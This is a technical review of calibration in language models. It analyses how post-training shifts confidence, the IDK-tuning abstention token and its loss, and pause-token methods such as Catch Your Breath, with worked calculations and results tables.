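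To predict whether more training data would help, Cao and colleagues use a simplified model that goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law, so the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of generating a token seen only once is then proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

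For English text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and extra data hardly helps, because it keeps introducing new rare tokens. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text rose.

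On ordinary text, the gap between the two barely shrank with model size. The fitted exponents were about 0 for the older models, Llama 2 and Pythia, and −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On code, they were about −0.2 for the older models and −0.35 for the newer ones. If data grows in proportion to model size, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10 billion times as much data at an exponent of −0.1 and a thousand times as much at −1/3. The measured exponents are close to the predicted ones, but three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

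These results are compatible with good calibration on short answers. A model would have to correct its entropy by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after that token. Cao and colleagues prove that, given a predictor of future entropy, such a correction can work without raising log loss, but their procedure takes too much computation to use. The correction would improve the model, but it probably wouldn't be easy for a model to learn.

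Developers reduce entropy by excluding unlikely tokens during sampling, which raises log loss. Instruction tuning has a similar effect and leaves the largest models with too little entropy.

### How post-training shifts confidence

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, usually with log loss, so the argument for calibration can still apply. Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives answer i a probability of pᵢ, and this answer has a chance qᵢ of being right, the expected reward is

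Σ pᵢqᵢ

An all-or-nothing reward for correct answers is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. A model that fully maximized this reward would give 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues also name such rewards as a cause of poor calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one trained further with direct preference optimization. That method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule for answers. The pattern fits the theory, although it comes from a single base model.

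Post-trained models can have skewed token probabilities even when no answer is more correct than another. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which Llama-2-13B-chat, when prompted for a random number between 1 and 10, gave "5" a probability of over 60%. They also describe models that correctly repeat a coin's stated 70% chance of heads but whose token probabilities for the next toss don't match it.

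Supervised fine-tuning can still change how useful confidence scores are. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 scores on six models in translation, question answering and maths. It uses "calibration" to mean how well a score ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to resolution. After tuning, this ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant.

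The even split seems to be partly an effect of the scoring. High token probability indicates confidence and high entropy indicates uncertainty, so the two scores should improve or worsen together once one scale is reversed to match the other. Their reported changes are instead almost exact opposites, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation, so the same shift was apparently counted once as an improvement and once as a decline.

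Average token probability alone ranked outputs better after tuning in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations. Four of the five declines were in maths. Before tuning, the models' outputs were often not proper attempts at the task, so some of these changes may reflect the models learning to do the task at all.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same pool of maths problems:

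- supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model
- reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers
- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities on them

Their confidence score is high when one next token is much more likely than the others. The score is not a probability, so it can't be compared with an error rate, but it can show whether the model is more confident on problems it solves than on problems it doesn't. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

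| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, so reversing its score would predict success with an AUROC of 0.68. Once the solutions were complete, its confidence helped to pick out the right ones. Distillation had the opposite effect. Confidence was useful early on, but towards the end it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. A reasoning model's confidence score can therefore mean different things at different points in the same answer.

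### Stated confidence, token probabilities and abstention

A model can also state its confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares stated confidence with token probabilities in four post-trained models. Each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with a single digit. In a separate step, it was shown its own answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, such as "Likely" for 60% to 70%. The researchers also rescaled the token probabilities with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions.

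| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, raw token probability | ECE, rescaled | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

For three of the four models, raw token probabilities were less well calibrated than stated confidence, but rescaling reversed this. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and rescaling doesn't affect that. Mapping each level of stated confidence to an accuracy learned from other questions reduced its ECE to 0.032 or less. But its AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, so it still did a poor job of identifying wrong answers.

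The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o had been wrong on 36% of questions when it had to answer, but it now abstained on 57%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose only from 64% to 69%. If those answers were the same as before, GPT-4o had originally been right on about 60% of the questions it now abstained on.

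Rescaled token probabilities and stated confidence both helped predict which questions a model would abstain on. Token probabilities were the better predictor for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, while stated confidence was better for Gemma and, narrowly, Qwen. Using both worked best for all four. Overall, stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as token probabilities did, even though it was much worse at identifying errors. Whether a model abstains may therefore depend partly on a self-assessment that is only weakly related to whether its answer is wrong.

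To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers pushed Gemma's internal activations towards those typical of high-confidence or low-confidence questions while it answered. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

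This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because the researchers defined high-confidence questions as those where the best answer's probability exceeded the abstention option's by a wide margin. Their intervention may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to abstain.

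## The [IDK] token: moving probability away from wrong predictions

When a language model mispredicts the next word of its training text, ordinary training shifts probability to the correct word. In December 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed shifting some of that probability to an abstention token, [IDK], instead. Their method, IDK-tuning, continues training an existing model on ordinary text and needs no labelled questions. Tuned models give far fewer wrong answers, but neither the original work nor the follow-ups below show that the token's probability matches an error rate.

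### The training target

At each position in the text, the method checks whether the model's most probable token is the one that actually comes next. If it isn't, the method computes an uncertainty factor:

λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, and p(top) is the probability of its favourite. The usual training target puts 100% on the correct token. IDK-tuning puts 1 − λ on the correct token and λ on [IDK], so the loss becomes

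−(1 − λ) ln p(correct) − λ ln p([IDK])

Suppose a model gives Germany a probability of 50% and France 30% as the next word after "Paris is the capital of". Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.5) = 0.2, and the target is 80% France and 20% [IDK]. If the model gives Germany 80% and France 4%, λ rises to 0.475 and the target is 52.5% France and 47.5% [IDK].

Cohen and colleagues say λ grows with the model's uncertainty, but the formula only measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top token. λ is therefore close to its maximum when the model is confidently wrong, but close to zero when the correct token is nearly as probable as the top token, which most people would call uncertainty.

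The ½ in the formula is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set without tuning it. It ensures that the correct token always keeps at least half of the target. A further safeguard applies when the model's top token is correct. In that case λ is zero, and the loss includes a penalty for false abstention:

−ln p(correct) − ln(1 − p([IDK]))

The penalty is 0.11 when [IDK] has a probability of 10% and 2.3 when it has a probability of 90%. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed, and the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

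### What the loss rewards

Cohen and colleagues don't derive the probability at which [IDK] should settle. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their formulas.

Take a context that token A follows 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time, and a model whose top token is A. When A comes next, the whole target is on A. When B comes next, B gets 1 − λ and [IDK] gets λ. Log loss is lowest when each probability equals its average target, so without the penalty

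- p(A) = 0.8
- p(B) = 0.2 × (1 − λ)
- p([IDK]) = 0.2 × λ

The factor λ depends on the ratio of p(B) to p(A), which is 0.25 × (1 − λ). Substituting this ratio gives λ = ½ × (1 − 0.25 × (1 − λ)), so λ = 3/7. The probability of [IDK] settles at 0.2 × 3/7, or about 0.086.

The penalty applies in the 80% of cases where A comes next. It raises the total weight from 1 to 1.8, so the probability of [IDK] falls from 0.086 to 0.086 / 1.8, or about 0.048. Both values are well below the greedy error rate of 0.20.

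This calculation treats λ as a constant when computing the gradient. If the gradient also passes through λ, the figure without the penalty changes only from 8.6% to about 8.5%. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, which a short tuning run may not do.

The same method gives the values for other distributions. The last column is the top answer's probability divided by the total probability of all tokens except [IDK].

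| True shares of the next token | Greedy error rate | [IDK], no penalty | [IDK], with penalty | Top answer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 40% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 67% |
| 75% and 25% | 25% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 80% and 20% | 20% | 8.6% | 4.8% | 87.5% |
| 50%, the rest over many rare tokens | 50% | 25% | 17% | 67% |
| 20%, the rest over many rare tokens | 80% | 47% | 47% | 24% |

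In the last row [IDK] is itself the top token, so the model's top token is never correct and the penalty never applies.

An [IDK] probability of 10% can occur with a greedy error rate of either 40% or 25%, so the token's probabilities can't be converted into error rates. With two possible answers and no penalty, the [IDK] probability peaks at 11%, when the answers are split two to one.

The loss also distorts the probabilities of the remaining answers. An answer that is right 80% of the time ends up at 87.5% after rescaling, because [IDK] takes its probability entirely from the less likely token. Rescaling would recover the original probabilities only if [IDK] had taken the same proportion from every token. Before rescaling, the top answer's probability is still the correct 80% without the penalty, but 83% with it.

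The safeguards keep [IDK]'s probability from matching the error rate. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the 80/20 case has a solution at λ = 1, where B drops to zero and [IDK] settles at 0.20, the greedy error rate. A matching solution exists whenever one token is right more than half the time. But in another solution, [IDK] has all the probability. Once [IDK] is the top token, every correct token counts as a wrong prediction, and its share of the target shrinks along with its probability. This could explain the collapse that Cohen and colleagues saw. A cap of ½ rules out the all-[IDK] solution, but it also keeps [IDK] at or below 50%, even where the model would be wrong 99% of the time.

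### Which kind of uncertainty the token registers

Two rows of the table have a greedy error rate of 50%. The [IDK] probability is zero if a single other token accounts for the remaining half, and 17% to 25% if many rare tokens share it. So [IDK] receives probability when the model strongly prefers one token but the correct one is often much less likely, not when the model is evenly split between two answers. A model that gives 50% each to 1648 and 1658 as the date of a treaty would not learn from this loss to put any probability on [IDK].

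The [IDK] token can often register missing knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about a person, and its best guess at the person's occupation, "politician", is right for 20% of such people. If the other 80% have a wide range of occupations, [IDK] ends up with a probability of about 47% and "politician" with 13%, so greedy decoding would output [IDK]. By this calculation, [IDK] overtakes the best guess only when that guess is right less than about a third of the time, or less than about a quarter of the time with the penalty.

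The loss does not separate missing knowledge from ordinary variety in language. Many different words can follow "She opened the door and saw a", and the one in the training text will usually be less likely than the model's top prediction. Whenever this happens, some of the target probability moves to [IDK], even though the model isn't missing a fact. Konstantin Dobler, who developed the method with Roi Cohen, raised this problem in *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview with their institute, HPI. He said that some questions have several correct answers and that creative writing has no defined right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to selected tokens, such as names. When they tested summarisation, they ignored [IDK] because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

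### Results on factual questions

Cohen and colleagues tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on a billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, then tested it on sentence completions. They used GPT-4 to turn the questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, into unfinished sentences. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

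They compared the tuned model with three ways of making the original model abstain:

- The confidence threshold accepts an answer if its first token has a high enough probability. The researchers chose the threshold on separate questions.
- P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true.
- The semantic entropy baseline groups sampled answers by meaning and accepts one only if its group contains more than half of the samples.

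| | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| P(True) | 58.8 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

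On TriviaQA, tuning cut the share of questions answered wrong from 48% to about 20% without lowering the share answered right. On PopQA, the share answered wrong fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but the share answered right also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. The tuned model's F1 on PopQA is therefore lower than that of the original model, which never abstains.

IDK-tuning had the highest precision on all five sets of sentence completions, three of which came from LAMA, an older fact-completion test. Its F1 lead over semantic entropy was only 0.3 to 1.7 points. Cohen and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so it's unclear whether leads this small would recur. The tuned model does have the advantage of not needing several samples per question. Mistral-7B scored about the same as the original after training on the same text from The Pile with the ordinary loss, so extra knowledge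 from that text doesn't explain the gains.

On a group of standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, average precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and recall fell to 20.8%. These averages imply that the tuned model abstained on more than half of the questions. This is unexpected given the calculation above, in which [IDK] never becomes the top token if only four answers are possible. The model may have learned to associate [IDK] with difficult questions more broadly than the lowest-loss solution requires. The scoring method could also explain the abstentions, since Cohen and colleagues don't say how they compared [IDK] with the listed options.

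The trade-off was most extreme for BERT, an older and much smaller model that fills in missing words. On the part of LAMA drawn from the SQuAD reading test, its precision rose from 9.5% to 80.2%, but it answered only about 8% of the questions.

### Small models and remaining errors

The method failed on the two smallest Pythia models, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. [IDK] started with a random embedding, and these models initially gave it a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Log loss grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the first training steps produced very large gradients. The models' predictions then flattened towards equal probabilities for all tokens, and at the worst point none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Both models partly recovered but remained well below their original level.

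This problem differs from the collapse towards [IDK] and depends on how the token is initialised. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a different initialisation, or a small initial bias towards [IDK], would prevent it. Training was stable for models with 410 million parameters or more. Recall and F1 rose steadily with model size, while precision rose only slightly.

The researchers also examined 200 incorrect outputs from each of three tuned models by hand.

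| Incorrect outputs | Mistral-7B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as before tuning | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Right before tuning, wrong after | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| Wrong before tuning, differently wrong after | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Abstention in words, such as "unknown" | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

Most of Mistral-7B's remaining errors were mistakes that the original model had already made and that [IDK] failed to catch. About one in six was an abstention in ordinary words, which counts as an error because it contains no correct answer. In 9% of the errors, the model had been right before tuning, so the training changed some answers as well as blocking others.

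### Why higher precision does not show calibration

Cohen and colleagues call IDK-tuning "a novel calibration method", but their paper, including its appendices, reports no reliability diagram or expected calibration error. They say they replace a continuous probability of error with a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model is correct.

Precision depends only on which questions the model answers. If [IDK] has 40% of the probability and the best answer has 30%, the model abstains, just as it would if [IDK] had 99%. Precision is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which probability matches the error rate.

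The published figures allow a rough comparison between how often the tuned model abstained and how often the original model was wrong. The tuned model's coverage, the share of questions it answered, is its recall divided by its precision, which gives 72% on TriviaQA and 26% on PopQA.

| | Original model's error rate | Tuned model's abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48% | 28% |
| PopQA | 64.5% | 74% |

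The abstention rate was 20 percentage points below the error rate on one set and about 9 points above it on the other, so good precision is compatible with abstaining too rarely or too often relative to the error rate. These gaps don't test the token's probability, because an abstention rate only counts the questions where [IDK] had the highest probability.

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often the tuned model output [IDK] on questions the original model had answered wrongly and on those it had answered correctly. Raising the cap increased both rates, so how often a model abstains depends partly on a setting the developers choose. In the calculation, the token's probability also depends on this setting. In the 80/20 case without the penalty, a cap of ¼ would reduce [IDK]'s probability from 8.6% to 4%, although the model's answers would be wrong just as often.

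### Follow-ups

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, the closest follow-up. SEAL uses the same factor and cap and the same kind of penalty, applied while fine-tuning models on questions and answers, and its token is called [REJ]. In the main experiments, the software compares several candidate answers as it generates them and lowers the scores of those during which [REJ] had a high probability. The model never outputs [REJ] in these experiments. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on PopQA was 39.0% with SEAL and 32.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

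Huang and colleagues report that [REJ] is well calibrated, based on 500 PopQA questions, half of which Llama-3-8B had answered correctly. The probability of [REJ] was below 10% on 75.2% of the questions in that half, and [REJ] was among the three most probable tokens on 77.8% of the others. These results are evidence of resolution, because the token helps to separate the two groups, but they don't show that its probability matches an error rate. The top-three result is weak evidence of such a match, since a token can rank third with a probability of 20% or 1%.

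In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) examined the tuned Mistral-7B's hidden states instead of the probability of [IDK]. For each of 16 question sets, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer would be right. Using the best layer of each model, the classifiers averaged 67.3% accuracy for the tuned model and 68.9% for the original, and they were more accurate for the tuned model on only 7 of the 16 sets. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that IDK-tuning makes such predictions more accurate.

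*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) objects that a token that competes with the answer forces a trade-off between accuracy and abstention. In its method, the model answers first and can then add an <IDK> token. The researchers sampled five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2-3B and added the token to the training example if all five were wrong.

The answer remains visible, so its accuracy is easy to check. Of the answers that carried the token, 92% were wrong on a set of general questions, 91% on medical questions and 78% on school science, compared with the model's overall error rates of 70%, 81.5% and 37%. The token therefore marks answers that are more likely to be wrong than average, but how likely depends on the set of questions. The token also appeared less often on questions that the original model answered correctly more often. Both results concern whether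 the token appears, and its probability has not been tested against the error rate.

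## Pause requests: a "don't know" output that asks for more computing

The don't-know output in Galashov and colleagues' *Catch Your Breath* delays a model's answer to allow more computing, while an abstention token ends the attempt to answer. Training raises the don't-know output's probability when another computing step should improve the prediction, which can happen whether the error rate is high or low. *Catch Your Breath* reports that this probability tends to be higher where the next step helps more, but the relation is weak. The paper doesn't compare the probability with an error rate.

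### Pauses that developers place

Goyal and colleagues showed that content-free pause tokens can help a model that has learned to use them. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on text with pauses at random positions, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a conventionally trained model on eight of nine tasks. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 18 percentage points. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

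Pauses helped much less when they were first added during fine-tuning, and in that case they lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Another model had pauses in pretraining but none in fine-tuning or testing. It clearly improved on only two tasks, so most of the gain seems to come from using pauses at test time.

Goyal and colleagues gave every question in a task the same number of pauses. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, instead inserted pauses before the tokens in each training solution to which the model gave the lowest probability. With this method, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 scored 56.3% on GSM8K, compared with 54.2% with pauses at random positions and 51.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Across three models and three datasets, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in six of nine cases and tied in one.

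This places pauses where the model would probably make an error, since it gives the correct token a low probability there. But the program uses the correct solution to choose the positions, and, as in Goyal and colleagues' method, the model never learns to predict a pause.

The gains may not all come from extra computing, because inserting pauses also changes what the model learns to represent at neighbouring tokens. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model on 3,000 maths problems with a pause after each step of the solution. Normally, at the full stop that ends one step, the model has to predict the first token of the next. A pause in between removes that task. After training, a classifier reading the model's internal state at the full stop could recover the step's numerical answer 28% of the time, about twice as often as without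 pauses.

### A sequence of decisions

*Catch Your Breath* trains the model to indicate when it is ready to answer. The first version, which Galashov and colleagues posted in October 2025, compared three losses in fine-tuning experiments. The revisions of May and November 2026 focus on the most successful loss, move the other two to an appendix, and add a model trained from scratch.

The main experiments allow four computing steps for each token: one on the real input token and up to three on pauses. At each step i, the model gives the don't-know output a probability dᵢ. After rescaling the remaining probabilities to add to 1, it gives the token that actually comes next a probability tᵢ. At the fourth step it has to answer. The probability that it answers at step i is

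sᵢ = d₁ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ)

with d₄ = 0. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| Step | Don't-know probability | Probability of answering at this step | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 60% |

Developers can also force the model to answer early. If ωᵢ is the probability that the system allows exactly i steps, the formula becomes

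sᵢ = d₁ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (ωᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)(ωᵢ₊₁ + … + ω₄))

With equal chances for all four limits, the probability of answering at step 1 in the example rises from 40% to 55%.

The word "request" is slightly misleading because, in both training and testing, the software inserts all three pauses after every token and processes them in parallel. The don't-know outputs only determine which step's answer counts, so an early answer saves no computing. Galashov and colleagues suggest that future versions could insert a pause only after a don't-know output.

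### The loss and the cost of delay

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over the steps at which the model might answer:

loss = −ln(s₁γ₁t₁ + s₂γ₂t₂ + s₃γ₃t₃ + s₄γ₄t₄)

The factor γᵢ is a discount for delay, equal to γ₀^(i−1). Waiting doesn't reduce the value of a correct answer when γ₀ = 1, but each extra step reduces it by 1% when γ₀ = 0.99. In the example above, the sum in brackets is 0.450 without a discount and 0.445 with one, so the loss rises from 0.80 to 0.81.

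To see what this trains the don't-know output to do, let Vᵢ be the expected discounted probability of the correct token once the model has reached step i. Without forced stops, V₄ = γ₄t₄, and for the earlier steps

Vᵢ = (1 − dᵢ)γᵢtᵢ + dᵢVᵢ₊₁

The loss is −ln V₁, and its slope with respect to dᵢ is

−(d₁ × … × dᵢ₋₁) × (Vᵢ₊₁ − γᵢtᵢ) / V₁

Training raises the don't-know probability, dᵢ, when the expected value of waiting, Vᵢ₊₁, exceeds the value of answering now, γᵢtᵢ, and lowers dᵢ when Vᵢ₊₁ is less than γᵢtᵢ.

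The table applies this rule to three cases with one possible pause and a discount of 0.99. The error rate is for an answer sampled immediately.

| Correct token's probability now | After a pause | Discounted value of waiting | Error rate now | Don't-know probability moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | 94.05% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.274% (unseen birthday) | 0.274% | 0.271% | 99.7% | 0 |

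If a pause would leave accuracy at 50%, it only adds a delay, so training pushes the don't-know probability towards 0 even though half the answers are wrong. If a pause would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, training pushes the probability towards 1 even though only 10% of immediate answers are wrong. Ranking the two questions by don't-know probability would put the one with the lower error rate first.

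A model can't always foresee whether a pause will help, and when it can't, its don't-know probability can settle between 0 and 1. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of token, and gives the correct token a probability of 50% on both. A pause raises this to 90% on one kind and lowers it to 20% on the other. Without a discount, the average loss is lowest at a don't-know probability of about 21%, which in this example matches neither how often a pause helps (50%) nor the immediate error rate (also 50%).

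### Too little computing or too little knowledge

A model may be wrong because it lacks a fact, such as a birthday that wasn't in its training data, or because it hasn't done enough computing. Galashov and colleagues designed the don't-know output to express the second kind of uncertainty, which arises when the model has not yet run enough steps to combine information from across the text.

The idea that pauses can remove some errors has mathematical support. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding pause tokens lets transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision compute functions that they otherwise can't. In the paper's experiments, two-layer models learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s when they had pauses, but appeared unable to learn this without them.

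The pauses in Galashov and colleagues' trained model look broadly consistent with this distinction. The model tended to use many steps after plural nouns such as "patients" and "students", where the next word depends on the wider context, and few after "didn" and "isn", where the continuation is obvious. It also didn't slow down on a string of digits in a sample text. Digits are often hard to predict, but more computing won't help if the preceding text doesn't determine them.

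The don't-know probability could still tend to rise with the error rate if difficult predictions usually gain more from extra computing. *CODA* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting how long models reason, assumes that harder questions gain at least as much from extra computing as easier ones at any given budget. Unseen birthdays are an exception, but the assumption may hold for many maths problems. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) provides some evidence of such a link in ordinary text. It reports that a model trained to choose its own number of computing steps for each token used more steps on tokens with a high log loss. This doesn't show whether any stopping probability matched an error rate.

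### The loss calibrates a mixture

With no discount and no forced stops, the sum inside the logarithm is

s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + s₄t₄

This is the probability of getting the correct token if the software samples every decision, including whether to stop. The loss is therefore the log loss of a mixture of the forecasts from all four steps, weighted by how often the model stops at each. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule, it is lowest on average when the mixture matches the true frequencies. This is an inference from the formula, and Galashov and colleagues do not report it.

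The loss does not require each step to be calibrated. Suppose token A comes next 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time. The model can pause once, and it assigns a 50% probability to "don't know" at the first step.

| | Probability of A at step 1 | Probability of A at step 2 | Probability of A in the mixture | Log loss of the mixture | Average log loss of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
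| Both steps calibrated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Neither step calibrated | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The *Catch Your Breath* loss is as low as possible for both models, even though each step of the second model is wrong by 20 percentage points. The argument that training on log loss removes easily corrected miscalibration would therefore apply to the mixture, but it would not guarantee that the individual steps are calibrated.

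The problem appears with greedy decoding. At step 1, the second model waits because it gives 50% to the don't-know output and 25% each to A and B. At step 2, it answers A with 90% confidence, but A is right only 70% of the time. Galashov and colleagues used greedy decoding in their benchmark tests, both for answers and for the don't-know output.

The don't-know probability can also be arbitrary. If both steps give A 70%, the mixture and the loss are the same no matter how often the model waits, so training doesn't favor one don't-know probability over another. A discount removes this ambiguity by making an immediate answer slightly better. The loss then equals the log loss of a slightly reweighted mixture plus a penalty for delay.

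Mixtures may also explain why Galashov and colleagues' model often answered before the last step even when there was no penalty for waiting, which surprised them. In the second row of the table, the log loss is 0.69 at step 1 and 0.76 at step 2, but 0.61 for the mixture. When two forecasts err in opposite directions, stopping early some of the time can be better than always using either one.

Training objectives for other adaptive models score each step separately. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, study models that run the same block of layers several times and use a learned gate to decide when to stop. The usual training objective averages the log loss across steps, weighted by the gate's stopping probabilities, and adds a penalty that keeps those probabilities close to a chosen distribution. In the example above, the weighted average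 would be 0.61 for the first model and 0.73 for the second, so this objective would favour the first model, whose steps are calibrated.

But scoring each step separately doesn't turn the stopping probability into an error rate. One of the alternative losses in the appendix to *Catch Your Breath* works this way, and Galashov and colleagues derive its optimum for a given correct token:

sᵢ is proportional to ρᵢtᵢ

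Here ρᵢ is the developers' target probability for stopping at step i. If the targets are equal and the correct token has the same probability at every step, the model should stop at each of the four steps 25% of the time. Its don't-know probabilities should then be 75%, 67% and 50% at the first three steps, whether the correct token's probability is 10% or 90%. This loss also led to worse perplexity than the main one, and the stopping times hardly varied with the token or its context.

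### Perplexity and benchmark results

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better. Galashov and colleagues measured the perplexity of models from Google's Gemma family on web text.

| Model | No pauses | Three fixed pauses | *Catch Your Breath*, three pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, fine-tuned | 12.17 | 11.98 | 11.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 10.67 | 10.36 | 10.13 |
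| Gemma 1 2B, trained from scratch | 12.89 | 12.50 | 12.05 |

The models with fixed pauses always answered at the last pause. They had the same data, memory and computing as the models trained with *Catch Your Breath*, and differed only in the loss. For the fine-tuned 4B model, *Catch Your Breath* improved on fixed pauses by 2.2%, or about 0.022 in log loss per token. Fine-tuning with *Catch Your Breath* needed a third as much data to match the model without pauses.

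These figures don't show whether the improvement came from better calibration or from higher resolution.

The gains on benchmarks were less consistent. The table shows the accuracy of the 4B model, which the researchers fine-tuned further on GSM8K before testing it on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | No pauses | Three fixed pauses | *Catch Your Breath* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 24.7% | 24.7% | 27.9% |
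| MMLU | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| GSM8K | 47.6% | 53.4% | 53.7% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement came from having pauses at all. The lead over fixed pauses was 0.3 percentage points, or about four of the 1,319 test problems. In HellaSwag, models choose among four endings to a passage, so guessing would get about 25% right, and all three results are close to that. The clearest sign of a benefit from the new loss is the 1.3-point lead on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

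The don't-know probability also depended on settings the developers chose. A discount of 0.99 led the 2B model to answer earlier, with only a small rise in perplexity. Forcing early stops during training raised perplexity much more and, unexpectedly, made the model more likely to wait. Galashov and colleagues suggest that its worse predictions may explain this.

### Does the model ask when a pause would help?

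Galashov and colleagues tested whether the don't-know probability at each step was higher when the next step would improve the prediction. They measured improvement as the change in the correct token's probability, tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the ranking of tokens by don't-know probability with their ranking by improvement. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

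| Decision | No discount | Discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pause | 0.383 | 0.381 |
| Before the second pause | 0.157 | 0.208 |
| Before the third pause | 0.271 | 0.309 |

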